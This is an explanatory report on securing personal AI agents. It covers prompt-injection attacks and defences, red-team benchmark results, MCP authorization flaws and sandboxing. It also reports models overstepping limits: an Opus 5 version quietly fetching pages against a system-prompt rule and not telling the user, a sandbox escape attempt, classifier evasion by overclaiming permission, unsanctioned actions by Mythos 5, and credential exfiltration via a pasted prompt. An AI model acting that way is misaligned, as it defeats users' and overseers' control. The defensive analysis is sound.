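Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, described such a case in October 2026. He was using Grok Bot, a product from xAI (also called SpaceXAI) that lets a customer run several bots. Heaton, drawing on Business Insider's report, says that Mac set up a "CFO" agent with read-only access to his personal bank accounts to send him a monthly report on them. Mac told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents that he named "My Personal Exec Team".

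On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. Colleagues could see Mac's balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the post appeared under Mac's name, and that the agent apologized and offered to delete it.

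The data leaked because there was no boundary between Mac's agents. He had connected his work Slack to one of them, and they all shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) likewise traces the leak to the cloud computer that the agents shared. The limit on the bank accounts did not fail, because the agent only needed to read them.

According to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*, all the bots on an account use one computer, with the same files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, and an installed connector is available across the account. Each bot has its own screen, but the screens are "not separate security boundaries". This design lets one bot continue another's work, but it also means that a customer who wants to know what one bot can do must consider the connections of all of them.

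Mac had instructed the agent to report only to him, but apparently nothing outside the model enforced this. The two similar names may explain the mistake, which a person in a hurry could also have made. Mac then disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, banking and payments, which removed the risk but also most of the agent's usefulness. A narrower remedy would have been to keep the bank connection on an account without Slack, since xAI isolates accounts from one another.

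### The confused deputy

An attacker can get an agent to misuse its access by exploiting what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that holds authority on someone's behalf. It is confused when a person without that authority gets the program to use it for them. For example, a stranger who writes to the user can't delete anything from the user's calendar, but the agent can. If the stranger's message leads the model to request a deletion and the host runs the call, the calendar service receives a valid token and a permitted operation, with nothing to show that the stranger prompted it.

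Wei and Xiong argue that agents make the old confused deputy problem worse, because the deputy used to be a program with fixed behaviour and now a model generates its judgments. Delegating work to other agents adds more deputies and can defeat limits that apply to each agent separately. For example, two agents that are each allowed one purchase can buy the same thing twice.

Connectors can also be confused deputies. Some are run by an intermediary between the host and another company's service, which may use a single identity with that service for all its customers' software. Once a user has approved the intermediary, the service may skip its consent screen for later requests, even those from software the user has never seen. MCP's guidance therefore requires these intermediaries to get the user's consent separately for each piece of client software before contacting the service.

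The guidance also forbids such an intermediary from passing on the token it received from the host. The intermediary must accept only tokens issued for itself and get a separate one for the service behind it. If tokens worked at every service, an attacker who compromised one service could use its tokens at the others, and the logs would not show clearly who had made a request.

This protects the services from one another, but it leaves the intermediary holding a token for the user's account. An independent company that runs a notes connector, for example, could use its token to read the user's notes at any time, without a call from the host. The host's tool rules do not limit this access. Only the token's scope and the user's willingness to trust the company do.

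### Passwords and cards that the agent cannot see

Some accounts need a password or card number. A credential broker is software that holds these secrets and uses them for the agent. When the model proposes to sign in or pay, the broker supplies the secret outside the model session and returns only the result. The broker may be part of the host agent or a separate product.

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, reports that Claude can read the accounts a user links but can't see the bank password. Grok Bot asks the user to take over the computer to enter a password. For some connections, it instead offers a masked field whose contents stay out of the conversation.

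A broker keeps secrets such as passwords away from the model provider, the saved history and the agent's memory. A prompt injection cannot make the model reveal a password that was never in its input. If the broker also checks which website is requesting a password, it can block entry of the bank password on an imitation of the bank's site. The user can also revoke the agent's access without changing the password everywhere else.

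Hiding the secret from the agent doesn't let the broker stop the agent from using the account badly. An agent that has never seen the card number can still buy the wrong flight with it, and a stranger who deceives the model can make the agent pay without knowing the number. Whatever the agent reads after signing in enters the session, with or without a broker. Keeping a password secret may also do little to limit access. In Grok Bot, once the user has signed in to a site for one bot, the session is available to all the others.

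Besides storing secrets, a broker can enforce its own limits on an agent's actions, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted shops. With or without these limits, the broker becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it is an attractive target because it may hold the credentials for many accounts.

### MCP's rules and what servers do

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits. The protocol's authorization rules came after its release. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, because MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, and a revision that June required servers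 to check that each token was meant for them.

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP tightened the authorization rules again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements and stresses that none is a new idea. For example, when a response names the authorization server that sent it, the host must now check that this is the server it meant to use. The host must also use the credentials that identify it to one authorization server only with that server. These rules matter because a personal agent may deal with a dozen authorization servers, one of which could be hostile.

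Authorization is still optional under MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the host is not supposed to use OAuth, and instead gets its credentials from its environment. The user then sees no consent screen from MCP, and the server's authority is limited only by what those credentials allow.

Zhou and colleagues measured what remote servers do in practice. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, then sent each an opening message in MCP's format. This left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers inspected a random 100 of them and found that one was not a real MCP server.

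| How the server authenticates callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The team examined some of the open servers in the first row and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, held a company's customer records. The company had intended the server for internal use but had left out authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company.

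They also tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and confirmed 325 flaws by hand, with at least one on every server. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account, though the researchers did not access real users' data. The most common kind, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new client software register without prior arrangement. The servers did too little to check who was registering. MCP's July 2026 version, published after this study, deprecates the method but keeps it for compatibility.

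The researchers selected the 119 servers by taking those that offered dynamic registration and removing duplicates, servers they couldn't reach or run, and 316 that had strict company access controls. Better protected servers were therefore probably less likely to be tested. The finding shows that flaws were very common among servers open to any new client, but not that every OAuth server has one.

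*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth. This figure is higher than Zhou and colleagues', but it includes servers with fixed tokens, which they counted separately. Some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess, so they gave little more protection than no token. Some servers also offered tools for running commands on the machine without requiring a credential. A user who connects an agent to such a server may share it with anyone who finds its address, even after checking every consent screen carefully.

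### Tools that change after approval

A user's approval of a remote connector can go out of date because the operator can later change a tool's description or the code behind it. Local tools change only when the user installs an update, though *Why MCP security is different* notes that few people check what an update changes.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, traces the problem to the lack of any built-in way to verify that a tool's definition is still the one the user approved. It also finds that current hosts don't warn users when a definition changes. Public directories are of limited help. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry keeps versions of a server's general description, software packages and address, but not of its tool definitions, so it doesn't show when what a tool does has changed.

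The token's scope still limits some of the damage. If the user granted only permission to read mail, a changed connector can't use that token to send any. But it doesn't need a wider scope to return false messages, forward the mail it reads to someone else, or use a new description to get the model to put more private data into each call.

A host can save the tool description that the user approved, compare it with the current one and ask for approval again if they differ. Hosts may already have a copy to compare, since the July 2026 version of MCP lets them cache the list of tools. The comparison would detect a rewritten description, but not new code behind an unchanged one.

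A host has to test a tool to detect changes in its behaviour, because the server's version number may not reveal them. *ProbeID* (2026) reports a 77-day test that repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave responses that differed from the original ones, although every server's recorded version number stayed the same. Such differences can have innocent causes. The paper also reports a test of a check that verifies a tool's identity, using 16 tasks in which a server changed after approval. The check reduced the share of calls that returned something the original server would not have returned from 6.3% to 1.7%.

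## Can instructions to the model enforce security?

A connector's rewritten description or a stranger's email can redirect an agent only if the model follows it. Developers therefore tell the model to ignore commands that arrive by email, train it to resist them, and screen what it reads. Users add their own rules, such as "ask me before sending", but none of these measures changes what the agent's access tokens allow it to do.

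### What developers try

| Defence | In the request about Ana | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Tells the model never to take orders from mail | The stranger's message outweighs the rule |
| The user's own rule | "Ask me before sending" | The model decides that the rule doesn't cover this case |
| Marked-off text | The host puts markers around each message and tells the model to treat the contents as data | The model follows text inside the markers anyway |
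| Instruction ranking | Training teaches the model to put the developer and the user above the mail | An attacker finds wording unlike the training examples |
| Injection classifier | A separate program reads each message first and flags the stranger's | It misses the stranger's message, or flags Ana's |

Developers teach a model to rank instructions by training it on conversations in which a low-ranked source, such as a web page, conflicts with the user's request. They reward responses that follow the user's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the resulting protection as probabilistic at best.

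Anthropic runs classifiers it calls probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The check has to happen before the model acts because there may be no sign of the attack afterward. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned message has led an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

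A host can also give the mail to a second model, which returns structured facts (Friday, after two o'clock) instead of the original text. This keeps most of the stranger's wording away from the model that chooses the tool calls. But if the main model treats the second model's output as more trustworthy than raw mail, it is more likely to follow any hostile text that gets through.

### Why instructions and data stay mixed

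A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. The host joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's message into one sequence, and the model calculates each new token from the whole sequence. Markers show where each part begins and ends, and a careful host can stop a message from containing forged markers. But nothing in the calculation prevents the message itself from influencing the next tool call, and the model needs that influence to choose a time based on Ana's message.

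Databases once had a similar problem. If a website pasted a visitor's name straight into a database command, a visitor could type a command instead of a name and the database would run it. Prepared statements solved this by sending the command with a gap where the name goes. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. Processors have a comparable protection, which blocks code from running in memory marked as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites both as examples of what agents lack. A model has no stage that fixes the meaning of the user's instruction before the mail can affect it.

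The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Attackers have so far evaded both defences that mark off text and detectors that look for embedded instructions. Instructions can also be hidden in images, video and audio, which matters for an agent that works from screenshots. No one yet knows whether it is possible to build a capable model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

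A model that ignored every instruction it found would also be much less useful. If the user says "check me in for my flight", the airline's email may explain which page to open and what to enter, and the agent has to follow those directions. The paper gives similar examples, such as learning to use software from its documentation. Web browsers face the same need because pages constantly load new code, but they limit what that code can do based on the address it came from. An agent often can't tell where an instruction came from, and has no equivalent limit on how much authority to give it.

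Perfect separation of instructions from data would leave another gap, because the data can be false. The stranger might give no instruction and only state that Ana has a new email address. A model that treats this purely as data, and accepts it as true, will send the reply to the wrong person.

### What the attack tests found

Developers test these defences by attacking them. In May 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute across 19 scenarios. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what the model does, the success rate was 5–6%.

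These two numbers look inconsistent. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

An attacker who learns from failures should do better than that, not worse. Rounding may explain some of the difference, because "about 0.1%" could mean 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give a success rate between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If one scenario in ten gave the attacker a 1% chance per attempt and the other nine gave none, the average for a single attempt would still be 0.1%. But 100 attempts would succeed in only 6.3% of scenarios, because most attempts would be made in scenarios where the attack cannot succeed.

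Tests of Claude Opus 5 show this kind of clustering. In the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests), Anthropic reports that 0.54% of attacks succeeded against an agent operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan's attacking software had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. If attempts had succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would have worked in about nine scenarios. Instead, all the successes came from one scenario, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked. The 0.54% average would therefore understate the risk to a user whose agent mostly does that kind of task.

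Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because the company's models scored so well that the results no longer distinguished them. Gray Swan's replacement uses attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic reports that on the September 2026 version, which has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since upgraded Fable again (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

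In the July version of the benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% within 15 attempts, less than half its September figure. Between July and September, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic switched on classifiers that route some requests to an older model.

Both versions replay attacks that people had already found. To test against an attacker that improves, Gray Swan trains attack software called Shade against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. For the September system card, Gray Swan also ran a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below are for models that write out their reasoning before acting.

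| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, stronger attacker with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

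Opus 5's resistance fell from 97% of attempts to 9% when only the attacker improved. An attack success rate therefore applies to a model and a particular attacker, and is a poor guide to how the model will fare against a different one. The probes cut the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but that attacker still broke every scenario at least once.

Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive. The attacker had practised on the test scenarios, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. The test also used coding tasks rather than email. But Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the 0.1% rate held for email, a message that agents read in 10,000 inboxes would succeed in about ten.

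In the stronger test, the only successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were on requests that a classifier had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier does this when it flags a request as possible hacking. The attacker failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This safeguard against misuse made the product less resistant to injection, and a user who chose Fable 5.1 for its robustness might have had a less robust model reading their mail.

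The most encouraging results come from browsers. Anthropic placed attacks in 110 web environments and tried each ten times. Of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a tool call. Opus 5 had earlier achieved the same result in 129 environments, which led to The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

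These results are not strong enough to call the problem "solved". Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, the attacks in the September test were developed against Opus 4.7, so the test measures how well auto mode stops attacks designed for an older model. The coding results show how much can change when the attacker trains for longer.

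### When the user supplies the harmful request

Instruction ranking protects users from strangers' instructions but does little when the harmful text comes from the user. In the February 2026 exercise, a deceived employee gave Claude such text, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same if given that script.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result rules out a fluke but doesn't estimate how often such tricks work in general. Anthropic's conclusion that only controls outside the model would have worked seems right for this case, because the model had no evidence that anything was wrong except the content of the request. The prompt also remained a hazard. When the team shared it in the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive marker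 to the thread so that they would notice if an agent read it.

Newer models may not be better at resisting malicious instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says that the weakness is in text that users paste in themselves, and that resistance to injections from web pages and tools improved. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, includes pasted text among the behaviours to plan for. Pasted text is hard to rank by source because the user sent it but may not have written it, or even read all of it.

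Software can also fake the user's instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in a browser. The extension waited for the user to click before running certain built-in tasks, but did not check that the click was real. Another installed extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. Training the model to distrust web pages would not have helped, because the security boundary failed between two extensions. Claude for Chrome has to verify that a click came from the user.

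### Rules broken without an attacker

An instruction can also fail without an attack. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly deleted a Meta researcher's mail, although the researcher had told it to confirm first. Such an instruction is only text in the model session, and the mail service never receives it.

Anthropic documents a similar failure in more detail. Its staff were using a near-final version of Opus 5 whose system prompt told it not to fetch web pages with command-line programs. If the approved tools couldn't retrieve a page, the model was supposed to say so and suggest alternatives. When this happened, it instead fetched the page from the command line and didn't tell the user. In its written reasoning, the model called the rule unambiguous, then argued that this reading would be absurd, and concluded that the rule didn't apply.

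Nothing in that session was hostile. The model interpreted the rule in a way that let it finish the task. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, so most users would rarely encounter one. But a personal agent that runs all day produces many outputs, and a single wrong deletion may be permanent. In another incident, an earlier version of Opus 5 tried to get past a sandbox's network restrictions to search the web. The request failed because the sandbox did not have the weakness the model tried to exploit.

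Such behaviour can affect outsiders under less controlled conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs when tested with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards.

Newer models also don't always follow instructions more reliably than older ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, ignored them less often, but it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 occasionally evaded safety classifiers, in some cases by claiming more permission than the user had given. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus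 5.5 is much less likely to act outside set boundaries.

A developer who has tuned a rule such as "ask before sending" for one model has to test it again on the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* notes that instructions written for earlier models and approval rules in system prompts may need attention because the new model behaves differently.

### The case for a more robust model

Model-level defences have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded on a Gray Swan benchmark 4.7% of the time with one strong attack, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For the later Opus 4.7, the rate after a hundred attempts was 5–6%, although the two tests may not have been identical. VentureBeat reports that in tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded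 against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 was 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14%.

Browser agents improved as much between two neighbouring models. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), found this more exciting than any of the model's other scores and called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". In *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Pogorelec (2026) describes the same kind of progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model designed for quick, repetitive work.

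This can turn an agent that any competent stranger could hijack into one that resists almost every attack it encounters. It also helps the other defences, because an outside check has fewer chances to fail when the agent proposes one bad action a year instead of a hundred a day.

A model can also judge meaning. When it writes to Ana, it can leave out the hospital appointment even if no one has written a rule about hospitals. It can recognise that a request to "confirm your details" makes no sense in a conversation about a meeting. A fixed rule can check only the recipient, the tool and perhaps a pattern in the text. Where a service offers only a broad permission to send mail, the model's judgement may be the only safeguard against an embarrassing message that the permission allows. Anthropic accepts that the model has to compensate where controls in the environment aren't available.

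### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against making the model the only security boundary. If a model has to interpret "don't share anything private", its interpretation determines what is allowed. Its behaviour can also vary between identical runs, and an attacker can change the input until the model does something forbidden. A reference monitor outside the model compares each proposed action with an explicit policy, however the model arrived at it. The paper acknowledges that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

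Adding a second model as a guard doesn't necessarily fix this. Anthropic says an attack on auto mode has to defeat the probes and the action classifier independently. If each missed one attack in 100 and their misses were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past both. The paper cites research in which attackers optimized separate attacks for a model and its guard, then combined them to get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often such an attacker would succeed.

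Removing a permission also makes an explicit policy stricter without lifting any of its existing restrictions, as long as enforcement still works. Training a model to resist one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that it will stay as resistant to others. Opus 5.5 apparently became more resistant to hostile web pages but less resistant to hostile pasted text in the same release.

The paper's position fits some of the failures above well. A rule that credentials may not leave the machine would have stopped the transfer in all 24 runs in which Claude complied. A host that blocks mail deletion until the user confirms it doesn't depend on the model retaining the instruction. Both rules describe the forbidden action in terms that a program can check.

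Other cases are harder to cover with a policy. When Muse gave a keyboard buyer Matt Robb's home address, it sent an ordinary message to someone it was supposed to be talking to. A policy against this would have to specify which facts are private, from whom and at what stage of a sale. The paper acknowledges that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. It also acknowledges that systems which translate a user's wishes into a policy usually rely on a model whose output nobody has verified. Writing a policy therefore brings back much of the ambiguity that the paper finds in instructions. The ambiguity is easier to handle in a policy, because the system can settle the policy before it reads any untrusted content, and a person can inspect the result.

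Controls outside the model also fail, as OpenAI's research agents showed when they got around their network restrictions. The paper's explanation is that the system's builders had not fully applied its principles, since no monitor checked the shared package service's requests. Someone who favours model training could likewise say, after any successful injection, that the model wasn't robust enough yet. The paper's explanation is stronger because investigators could identify the service, close the route and test that it stayed closed. After a model follows a stranger's message, its developer can train against that message and others like it, but has no list of the wordings that would still work.

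The paper's claim that attackers will always get through is still a conjecture, and the falling success rates of attacks leave room to doubt it. A model that provably separated instructions from data would ignore commands that a stranger writes into an email. But it would still follow the harmful prompt that the employee pasted, and it could still act on a false message about Ana's new address.

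## What can the host and the operating system enforce?

A pasted prompt designed to steal the user's cloud credentials does harm only if a process opens the credential file and the contents are sent over a network connection. The operating system controls both steps, and the host agent can add its own limits.

### Five controls

File permissions record which user accounts may read or change each file, so they protect one person's files from other users. But when a user starts a host agent, it normally runs under that user's account and can open whatever the user can. Newer systems therefore add permissions for individual apps. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* describes how, since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open certain files. The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads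 folders and iCloud Drive among the protected locations.

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies to one program and everything that program starts. The rules might let the program write to one folder and keep it off the network. A virtual machine (VM) gives the program its own kernel and files and hides the rest of the real machine from it. A credential store, such as the keychain on a Mac, encrypts passwords and access tokens and releases them only to approved programs. Egress control usually works through a proxy, a program that handles all outgoing traffic and checks each destination against an allowlist.

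| Control | What it checks | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The user account and the file | Someone else's account opening the user's saved mail | The user's own agent opening a file that the task doesn't need |
| Process sandbox | The process and the file or connection it asks for | A script opening the tax folder | A script ruining files in a folder where it may write |
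| Virtual machine | The folders and connections that the VM shares with the outside | Code inside the VM reaching any other file | What the code does to a shared folder |
| Credential store | The program asking and the secret it wants | A script reading the mail token | What the host agent does with the token |
| Egress control | The destination, and sometimes the request itself | A connection to the stranger's server | Private text going out through a permitted mail service |

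None of these controls can detect why an agent sends a message. If the agent emails Friday's calendar to the stranger instead of two free slots to Ana, the host still connects to the same mail service with the same access token. The operating system can identify which process made the connection and which network address it reached, but encryption hides the recipient and the text. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could read both, but it would need a rule about who may receive what. When a connector runs on another company's servers, a sandbox on the user's laptop doesn't limit what the connector can do to the mailbox.

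### Three ways to contain Claude

Anthropic combines these controls differently in three products, depending on who uses each one. Its chat service runs code in a temporary container, where a program called gVisor handles the code's requests so that they don't go straight to the server's kernel.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine because it needs their files, command line and network. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid little attention to the prompts, so Anthropic added a sandbox built on features of macOS and Linux, which cut approval prompts by 84%. Inside the sandbox, Claude can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. It can still read files, so the sandbox relies on the network restriction to keep secrets on the machine. A process outside the sandbox decides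 whether to apply it to each command, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can let a command run without it.

Claude Cowork is for general office work, and many of its users can't read a command well enough to approve it, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on. Cowork runs Claude's code in a VM on the user's computer. The only parts of the computer the VM can access are the folder the user chooses and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the VM gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

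| | Chat service | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Claude's code runs | A container on Anthropic's servers | A sandbox on the user's machine | A VM on the user's machine |
| Which of the user's files it can change | None on the user's computer | Those in the project folder | Those in the chosen folder |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Commands that need an exception | Which folder to share |
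| Main drawback | Claude can't work on local files | The user has to understand commands | The computer has to start a whole VM |

Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. With the last setting, an agent that misunderstands "clear out the old drafts" can't delete them, though it may still be able to overwrite them. A symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside the shared folder can lead outside it, so the host must work out where the link leads before checking whether that location is allowed.

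In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the VM too, so no process outside had the authority to grant Claude an exception. But the whole product froze when the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the local connectors, because some need other programs on the computer, such as databases. The loop can therefore call these connectors without the VM containing them, and Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs.

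Isolating Claude in a VM also prevented the security software that companies run on staff computers from monitoring activity inside the VM. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### Where the boundaries failed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a similar flaw in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. In the most direct case, it read the folder's settings before asking, and those settings could make it run a command. Whoever wrote the project could therefore run code on the machine of anyone who opened it, without involving the model. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings.

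The other failure involved Cowork's egress control. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the shared folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through Anthropic's API, the interface through which software uses Claude. Cowork needs the API to work, so the API's address was on the allowlist. The upload therefore succeeded even though the VM confined the code as designed and the proxy applied its list correctly.

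Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the VM that passes a request to the API only if it carries the VM's own session token. The check has to happen there, because on Anthropic's servers a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's software.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", having earlier thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing an address lets the agent use every function it can reach there, including any that the service adds later. A site that offers software to download may also let anyone with an account publish files, and a mail service that can send to Ana can also send to the stranger.

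A narrower rule might specify the address, the account and the operation. Anthropic could write one because it runs both ends of the connection and knows which token belongs to which VM. For a third-party service, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and parse the service's requests, and the proxy's developer would have to update it when those requests changed.

Anthropic also concludes that developers should look for weaknesses in the components they write themselves. gVisor, the VM software and the Linux feature that limits which kernel functions a program can call all held up, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed in Cowork.

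### OpenClaw's single boundary

OpenClaw's single trust boundary per gateway also covers stored conversations. By default, any agent running without a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway. In a household that shares a gateway, one person's agent could search another person's conversations. An owner can restrict this access in the settings, but according to OpenClaw, people who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

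By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval, which it calls an intentional choice about the user's experience. It says that most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It therefore advises owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then limit where the agent can act, and consider the model last. Because the design assumes that someone can manipulate the model, OpenClaw closes reports that show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox.

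This is close to the view that a blocked injection isn't a security violation. But with the default settings, there may be nothing to block the injection. If the agent may already run any command, a hostile email can make it run one without bypassing any policy. Restricting who may message the agent doesn't help either, because the agent finds the stranger's email itself while searching the inbox for Ana's.

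OpenClaw's security pages describe ways to limit the damage: sandboxing, restricted tool settings and a command that audits an installation. An expert who runs the agent on a spare computer with few credentials may reasonably leave some of these off. But someone who installs it on the laptop that holds their tax records has to know that these protections exist and turn them on.

### Faults in the host agent's own code

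The host agent's rules hold only if its code works. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents such as OpenClaw have no internal privilege boundary. The parts that build the model's input, load skills, run tools and check permissions all have the same access to the machine, so a fault in any of them can expose everything the user can reach.

Researchers collected the 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. They recovered the faulty source code for 446 of them, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common type of flaw, with 77 advisories, let a caller do something it wasn't authorized to do. Another 31 advisories covered flaws that let a file operation reach outside its permitted folder, and 15 involved symbolic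 links, the hazard that Anthropic describes in Cowork. These are ordinary programming errors, and attackers could exploit some of them without the model seeing any hostile text. The total depends partly on how many people were looking for flaws, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than agents that attract less scrutiny.

The team then tested whether automated tools could find such flaws. They used the 229 advisories from before April to write rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns, and tested the rules on the 217 later advisories.

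| Program | Later flaws found with standard rules | Later flaws found with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring was generous because it counted a flaw as found if the program flagged anything in a file that the eventual fix changed, even a different line for a different reason. On the current OpenClaw code, the two programs produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers inspected 25 from each, and only three in each sample matched the kind of flaw the rule described. At that rate, someone has to read about eight findings to get one that deserves attention. The study tested only OpenClaw, though the researchers expect many of the rules to work on similar agents.

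Users can't do this kind of audit, and an agent's developer can't be sure of finding every flaw. That is a good reason to put an operating-system boundary around the host agent as well as around the code the model writes. A sandbox around a single tool doesn't help if the fault is in the program that decides when to use the sandbox.

### Skills that run with the agent's access

Skills bring more code inside the boundary, because any scripts they contain run with the agent's access. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing et al., 2026) cites an audit of 13,728 skills from public marketplaces that found at least one critical risk in more than half.

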